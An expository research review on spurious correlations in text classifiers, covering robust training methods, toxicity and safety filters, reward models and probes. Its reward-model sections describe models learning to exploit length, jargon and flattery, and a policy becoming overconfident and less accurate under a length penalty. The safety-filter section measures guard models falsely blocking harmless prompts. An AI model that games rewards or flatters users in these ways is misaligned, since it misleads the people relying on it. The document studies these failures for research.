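In the invented collection of film reviews from the first section, one group would contain the 900 reviews in which the exclamation mark agrees with the label, and the other the 100 in which it disagrees. The cue classifier gets 0% right in its worst group and the reading classifier gets 88%, so choosing by worst-group accuracy favors the reading classifier, which scored lower on the ordinary test. To use this rule, developers have to know which group every training example belongs to.

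Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method fails when applied naively to large networks. Such networks can fit every training example, so their training loss is close to zero in all groups and the method has little left to improve. Penalising large weights more heavily or stopping training early solved the problem. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points on one natural language inference task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

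Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS kept rising with longer training, which may seem to conflict with early stopping. The results probably differ because models learn the rare counterexamples late in ordinary training, whereas worst-group training gives them extra weight from the start.

Invariant risk minimisation needs no description of the cue. It needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the cue predicts the label with different strength. The method looks for a representation Φ of the text on which one and the same final classifier w is the best choice in every environment. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the goal is to

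minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w also minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment separately.

This is too hard to compute, so developers use an approximation. They multiply the model's output scores f by a number w and check whether moving w away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment:

minimise Σ [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If the exclamation mark agrees with the label in 90% of reviews from one site and 70% from another, a classifier that relies on it should be 90% confident on the first site and 70% confident on the second. No single confidence level is best for both, so the penalty is positive. A classifier that relies on what the review says, and is right 88% of the time on both sites, can be 88% confident everywhere, so its penalty is zero. A larger penalty weight λ forces the model to rely less on features whose relationship with the label varies between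 sites.

Early results on text were mixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a large 2021 benchmark. In the same year, Dranker, He and Belinkov used MultiNLI's genres as environments and saw little benefit. The method did better when they built the environments to differ in how common a known cue was. A developer may therefore still need to know the cue to find environments in which it varies.

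### Borrowing features from the exceptions

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose a method that infers the exceptions from a model's mistakes. They first train a very small model, which tends to learn only the easy cues. Training examples that it gets wrong count as minority examples, and the rest as majority examples. While training the main model, they mix the representation of each majority example x_i with that of a random minority example x_j that has the same label:

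z_i = (1 − λ) h(x_i) + λ h(x_j), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.

Here h is the part of the model that turns a text into numerical features. If most harmless comments in a dataset mention men, for example, the method mixes in features from harmless comments that mention women. The label "harmless" remains correct, but a mention of men becomes a less reliable sign of it.

Korakakis and colleagues compared the methods on BERT-base, using a later version of product of experts by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. They also used HANS to test the models trained on MultiNLI, and PAWS to test those trained on Quora question pairs. The last two columns show results on a collection of tweets labelled for abuse, where the minority is the tweets that break the usual pattern.

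| Method | Knowledge needed | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS | All tweets | Minority tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% | 81.3% | 35.6% |
| Product of experts | A model of the cue | 83.8% | 69.7% | 89.1% | 51.3% | 69.5% | 53.1% |
| Worst-group training | The group of every example | 84.3% | 72.5% | 89.5% | 52.9% | 76.2% | 57.3% |
| Interpolated learning | None, inferred from errors | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% | 78.8% | 61.2% |

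On the two sentence-pair tasks, the methods lost at most about one point on ordinary data and gained 7 to 23 points on the harder tests. They lost more on the tweets, where the product of experts dropped almost 12 points overall while gaining 17.5 on the minority. None of the methods solved PAWS, where 56.9% is still a low score for a yes-or-no question.

Interpolated learning also helped larger models, raising the HANS score of T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5%. Korakakis and colleagues also report that when 5% of the training data had wrong labels, accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8% with ordinary training, but was 64.8% with interpolated learning. Mislabeling so little of the data rarely lowers accuracy this much, so something else may have gone wrong in that experiment.

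### Irrelevant cues and necessary ones

A model should ignore "Spielberg" but has to use "not", so the same treatment may not suit both. Joshi and colleagues tested this with "!!", which they had added to MultiNLI and which is irrelevant to the label, and with negation and word overlap, which are relevant to it.

One experiment split the training data by whether the hypothesis ended in "!!" and removed examples until each label was equally common in both parts. RoBERTa-large, trained on one part, was about equally accurate on both. A second experiment balanced the labels in the same way but compared pairs in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise with pairs in which under 20% did. A model trained on the high-overlap pairs did poorly on the low-overlap ones, especially when the correct label was entailment. Overlap and label were not correlated in its training data,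 so the failure had another cause.

Joshi and colleagues think that the two parts require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires knowledge of a synonym, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires some geography. Balancing the labels can't add knowledge that is missing from the examples. But the experiment is a harsher test than normal balancing, because developers would train on both parts.

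Another approach erases the feature from the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues used a method that trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. After around 300 rounds, little information about word overlap could be recovered from the representation, but accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had also dropped sharply. When they erased negation, task accuracy stayed high for longer and then fell suddenly. Erasing "!!" did no comparable harm, so the damage probably comes from losing information about overlap and not from the procedure.

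They also measured how easily a feature could be recovered after other kinds of training. Their measure, compression, is based on the description length that Lovering and colleagues used. It is how many times shorter a message about the feature becomes when the receiver has the model's representations, so a higher value means the feature is easier to extract.

| Training method | "!!" | Word overlap | Negation |
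|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Worst-group | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Balancing and worst-group training made "!!" much harder to extract, but none of the methods did this for overlap or negation. A model that handles "not good" correctly has to represent "not", so a detector can still find it. Joshi and colleagues confirmed this with sequences of ten numbers. A 2 that had no bearing on the correct label became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened, while a 2 that reversed the correct label stayed easy to extract even with no correlation.

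The "!!" result doesn't fit the explanation neatly. The product of experts barely reduced the compression of "!!", and even after balancing, a detector found it 97.7% of the time. Finding a feature in a representation is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it. This also matters for interpolated learning, which Korakakis and colleagues recommend partly because it lowers the compression of word overlap from 2.9 to 2.7. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and a lower value isn't obviously better for a feature that is needed for the task.

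### Correcting answers without retraining

Hospitals may be unable to retrain a large language model, and they rarely know in advance which irrelevant details affect its answers. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B discharge summaries and asked whether each of 16 diseases was present. Changing only the patient's gender in the prompt changed the answer in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

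Their method reads off, at each layer of the model, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It compares this margin at an early layer, m_e, with the margin at the last layer. If the two favour different answers, the method changes nothing. If they agree and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, it pushes the final answer towards the early preference. If they agree on "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes against it. The final margin m becomes

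m′ = m + 2αc,

where c is m_e for a push towards the early preference, −m_e for a push against it and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength.

The corrections fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were already correct, the net gain was about one correct answer per hundred. Prompting the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

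The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% across all diseases, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. It rose by more than three points for two diseases, venous insufficiency and hypertriglyceridemia. Sakib and colleagues checked whether the method acts specifically on gender. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and 4.9% of those that didn't, whereas a uniform push towards the right answer fixed about 14% of each. So the method seems to find errors caused by the cue, but most of the dependence on gender remains. The method still needs a few labelled examples to choose its settings.

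### What less reliance costs and gains

Grunenwald and colleagues give the clearest figures for accuracy before and after a correlation reverses. They created cues in three ways. For a label-generated cue, they inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other. For a confounded cue, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. For selection bias, they added nothing to the texts but kept more of those in which an existing feature agreed with the label. In the final test, they reversed the cue's correlation with the label.

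The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, to sort news into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

| Cue | Task | Before: ordinary | Before: IRM | After: ordinary | After: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
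| Label-generated | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated | Film plots | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounded | Helpfulness | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounded | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounded | Film plots | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection bias | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
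| Selection bias | Film plots | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

On average, IRM lowered scores by 5 points before the reversal and raised them by 33 after it. IRM does better on average if more than about 14% of future texts come from the reversed data and the rest resemble the training data. For the individual rows, this threshold ranges from 4% to 36%.

The same approach also worked on a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in a set of short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues selected training data in which gender matched the usual pattern for the profession in 99% and 80% of cases, then reversed the pattern for testing. Across ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

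These experiments trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which makes the comparison clean but differs from normal practice. Larger trainable models can satisfy the penalty without becoming any more robust. Grunenwald and colleagues also designed the environments so that the cue varied between them. IRM depends on this variation, and without it behaved like ordinary training.

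Results were less favourable with actors' names. Following Eshuijs and colleagues, Grunenwald and colleagues put names into 5% of the film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%. But accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6% when the name agreed with the label, and from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews with no inserted name. If names agreed with the label exactly half the time, and so predicted nothing, ordinary training would still be more accurate, at 72.2% against 69.9%. IRM would do better only if the name was misleading in more than about 60% of the reviews that contained one. The strong penalty had presumably removed some genuine signs of sentiment along with the names. A weaker penalty kept overall accuracy at about the level of ordinary training, but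 misleading names still caused most of the original loss of accuracy.

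## Classifiers in use: moderation, safety filters, reward models and probes

Researchers built most of the classifiers described so far for their own experiments. Websites also use classifiers to hide abusive comments, and AI companies use them to block dangerous requests and to score answers during training. Records from a live system can show that it makes mistakes, but seldom why. Suppose a site removes comments containing "gay" five times as often as other comments. The classifier may be reacting to the word itself, or comments containing the word may be abusive more often, in which case many of the removals are right. The records can't separate these explanations, because the comments differ in other ways too. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the word and leave the rest of the comment alone, which they mostly do with models that developers have released or with copies they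 train themselves.

### Toxicity detection

Lucas Dixon and colleagues gave an early account of the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Adding harmless texts with such identity terms to the training data reduced the problem.

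In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found a similar bias against African American English. In several widely used collections of tweets, features of this dialect correlated with offensive labels. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in the dialect as offensive as they were other tweets. When the researchers told annotators that a tweet was in African American English, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive. Part of the bias therefore came from the labels, and a held-out test with the same labels would count some of the classifier's mistakes as correct. Both studies mainly tested laboratory classifiers, but Sap and colleagues also ran a few phrases through Perspective, a live moderation service from Google, which gave the versions in the dialect higher toxicity scores.

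Later classifiers show the same bias. In *UNMASK*'s tests, BERT and RoBERTa still relied on the names of religious, racial and sexual groups. *Decodability Is Not Validity* reports a similar result for small classifiers that predict toxicity from the internal activations of two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The training comments were an extreme selection, in which 90% of the toxic ones mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and 90% of the harmless ones did not. The most accurate classifiers tended to give harmless comments about these groups higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. When toxic and harmless training comments mentioned the groups equally often, swapping the group's name shifted scores by only 4% to 8% of the gap between the scores of toxic and harmless comments. The mix of training examples therefore caused most of the bias in this experiment.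 The experiment doesn't show how large the bias is in a moderation service trained on a more ordinary mix.

Swapping the name of a group is also an imperfect test, because the swap can change more than the group. When two language models were used to check for such changes, both accepted only 13% of the swaps from Muslim or LGBTQ terms to Christian or straight ones. For example, replacing the couple in "the baker discriminated against the gay couple" changes what the comment claims. One model labelled more than half the comments as changed in toxicity, while the other labelled practically none that way. A group's name is therefore not always as irrelevant as a director's name in a film review, and a rule that the score must never change would be wrong for some comments.

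### Safety filters

A safety filter, or guard model, labels a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. A filter that relies on alarming words will block harmless requests that contain them. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, combines 250 safe prompts that look unsafe with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For instance, a question about killing a computer process can be contrasted with one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed because a filter that let everything through would make no errors on the safe ones.

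*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a range of released filters on tests of this kind. The paper also introduces a rival filter, LLaDA-Guard, so its comparisons need independent confirmation. LLaDA-Guard measures how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting the label directly as most filters do.

One of the tests, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. The table shows how often five filters wrongly flagged these prompts.

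| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Judging from the counts, each column has about 113 prompts. Granite Guardian's false alarms rose from 2 to 12, which is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen3Guard's rose from 0 to 4, which could be. The columns also contain different prompts, and a prompt with three trigger words may be unusual in other ways. Adding the words one at a time to the same prompt would better test whether they cause the false alarms.

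False alarms were far more common on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". The next table lists them alongside each filter's average F1 score on six tests that mix safe and unsafe texts. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when a filter misses unsafe texts or flags safe ones.

| Filter | False alarms on PHTest | Average F1 on mixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |
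| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |

ShieldGemma's 2% is not impressive, since its low F1 suggests that it seldom flags anything at this threshold. WildGuard had the best F1 of all the filters on XSTest (94.6) but still flagged almost a quarter of PHTest, so a good result on one set of alarming-looking prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Lek and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which presumably increased its false alarms.

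The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that changed the requests but kept the answers fixed. Each of 250 safe answers was paired with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and the filters judged the answer. With the unsafe request, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Since the answers were the same, the requests must have caused the difference. The difference was close to zero for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging requests and answers, so developers can largely avoid this fault.

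Lek and colleagues also gave the filters XSTest prompts a tenth at a time. In several filters, the probability of "unsafe" jumped from low to almost 1 as soon as a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. This jump can be reasonable, because half a prompt can look dangerous until the rest explains that the card's owner is a fictional character. It is a mistake if the filter still predicts "unsafe" once the explanation has appeared.

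All these results come from released models at fixed settings. A company that uses one of these models may choose another threshold or add other checks, so its users may see quite different rates of false alarms.

### Why training magnifies a reward model's bias

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that the developers can train the language model to get higher scores. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that people will choose y₁ over y₂ is

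σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. Training the language model then trades a high score against staying close to its original behaviour, π_ref, and a number β sets how much closeness counts. The best policy under this trade-off is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a short and a long answer, both equally good, but the long one scores 0.1 higher. This slight bias predicts that people would choose the long answer 52.5% of the time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set β to 0.02 in their main experiment. At that value, the odds of the long answer grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, and the language model would give it 99.3% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this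 optimum, but a language model can also write answers longer than any that people rated, and nobody knows whether the scores for those answers still reflect people's preferences. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that researchers have consistently seen reinforcement learning lengthen responses, and cites work in which length explained a significant part of the reported improvement.

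### Testing reward models with edited answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for such biases with pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The technical version of an answer about exercise, for example, changed "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote each edited answer back into a plain one, and the researchers compared these two versions so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

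The researchers scored the pairs with four reward models and had three commercial language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose between the answers. The models favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. Overall, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people over 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked the lists too.

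Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If people are evenly split over a pair, the majority vote of three people is close to random, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. The result for flattery is easier to interpret, because the commercial models chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. *UNMASK* had found similar links between format and preference in a benchmark, but had not tested any reward models. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The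 reward models had probably learned to treat the features as signs of quality and kept rewarding them where people did not.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, measures the resulting loss of accuracy. The better answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the worse answer has it in its hard pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *DynaCF* for two released reward models and two that they trained in the standard way.

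| Reward model | Source | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Released | 89.0% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | Released | 78.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Laboratory | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Laboratory | 90.3% | 49.8% |

On the hard pairs, the smaller Qwen3 model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the stylish wrong answer more often than the plain right one. Liu and colleagues raised its score to 50.0%, the same as guessing, by repeatedly checking during training which examples depended on style and giving those less weight. When they checked only once, before training, the score fell to 38.5%. They think this is because a reward model that hasn't yet learned a shortcut can't be used to identify which examples will encourage it.

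People's votes can supply test pairs without any rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes a large public collection of chatbot comparisons and keeps only those in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. The votes come from real users, but a test made up only of such cases can't show how common they are.

### When length matters to the rater

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats length as an attribute that doesn't cause quality and so should not affect the reward. This works when the extra length is padding. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for a long answer outright. In those cases a reward model needs to use length together with the rest of the text,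 which makes length more like "not" in natural language inference than like a director's name.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower standard, under which length should not change the reward when the answer's correctness stays the same. A wrong answer should therefore never win just because it is wordier. The paper cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that existing corrections for length often go too far and lead to poor performance later.

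Lamparth and colleagues show how such an overcorrection can look like a success. They tried a published correction on five reward models with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to different prompts, while a language model in training has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. In one re-test, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to school mathematics problems was 3.6 points less accurate than before the correction.

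### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often correct biases one at a time, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, criticise because length, tone and flattery can all serve as shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to the others when developers suppress length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a released reward model, but subtracted a penalty for every token, a word or piece of a word:

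r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λn/100,

where n is the number of tokens and λ is 0, 4 or 8. They repeated the training four times at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by stated confidence (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

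The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the language model also became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and exam scores would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. On their account, a language model that can no longer raise its score with length does so in other ways, and dropping expressions of doubt both saves words and sounds confident. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A penalty on every token could also have lowered accuracy directly, by cutting words that helped the language model reach the right answer. The rise in confidence is fairly small, and the experiment tested only one small language model with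 one reward model.

A length penalty might also have encouraged flattery. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. In the training experiment, however, the researchers found no significant change in the language model's tendency to give in to the user.

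They also prove that no score on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. In their proof, four language models start from different behaviour but train against the same corrected reward. All measurements on the fixed collection are identical, but only two of the models end up better than they would have with the uncorrected reward, because each model moves towards answers that the collection doesn't represent. The remedy is to train a language model on each version of the reward, or at least use each version to choose among a model's answers, and then compare the results on quality and on several features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of these comparisons.

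### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as sentiment, from a language model's internal activations. Researchers usually judge a probe by how well its scores separate texts that have the concept from texts that don't. *Decodability Is Not Validity* shows with a short calculation why good separation is not enough. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe computes T alone, and another computes T + 0.5N. The second gives praised service a score of 1 or 1.5 and criticised service 0 or 0.5, so both probes separate the two classes perfectly, even though the second probe's score also depends on the reviewer's opinion of the food.

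To test whether real probes do this, the study trained many of them on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each on data in which an irrelevant attribute agreed with the target 90% of the time. It then edited the texts to change only that attribute. The table shows how far the edits moved the score, as a percentage of the gap between the two target classes. Each range covers the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

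| Target | Edited attribute | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Sentiment of a product review | Mention of the writer ("I", "my") | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Sentiment of a product review | Negation words | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms, as a placebo, typically moved scores by only 1% to 6%, so editing alone doesn't explain the larger shifts. This comparison is weaker for the restaurant reviews, because the placebo edits were smaller than the edits that rewrote opinions of the food. Reversing the opinion of the service, which should change a service probe's score, moved the most accurate service probes by 84% to 119% of the gap. But rewriting the opinion of the food moved the same probes by anywhere from almost nothing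 to nearly the full gap, so a probe that responds strongly to service can also respond strongly to food.

In the product reviews, the correlation in the probe's own training data mattered more than the one found in ordinary reviews. Ordinarily, negation goes with negative sentiment, while words like "I" and "my" are about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. But after training on data in which each agreed with sentiment 90% of the time, the probes depended on "I" and "my" at least as much as on negation. When the study removed the correlation from that data, most of the systematic effect disappeared, though individual restaurant reviews still shifted.

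Developers who have labels for the unwanted attribute can choose better probes without editing any texts. They test the candidates on examples where the attribute suggests the wrong class and keep the one that does best. When the candidates included probes from which the researchers had removed information about the attribute, this method cut the effect of gender on the Qwen occupation probe from 22% of the gap to 3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect of food on the service probe fell only from 69% to 34%.

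The study used laboratory probes on released language models, and language models rather than people screened the edits. It tests which features of a text a probe's score depends on, but not how the language model uses those features. Someone must also name the unwanted attribute in advance, so a probe that ignores gender might still depend on an attribute nobody thought to label.
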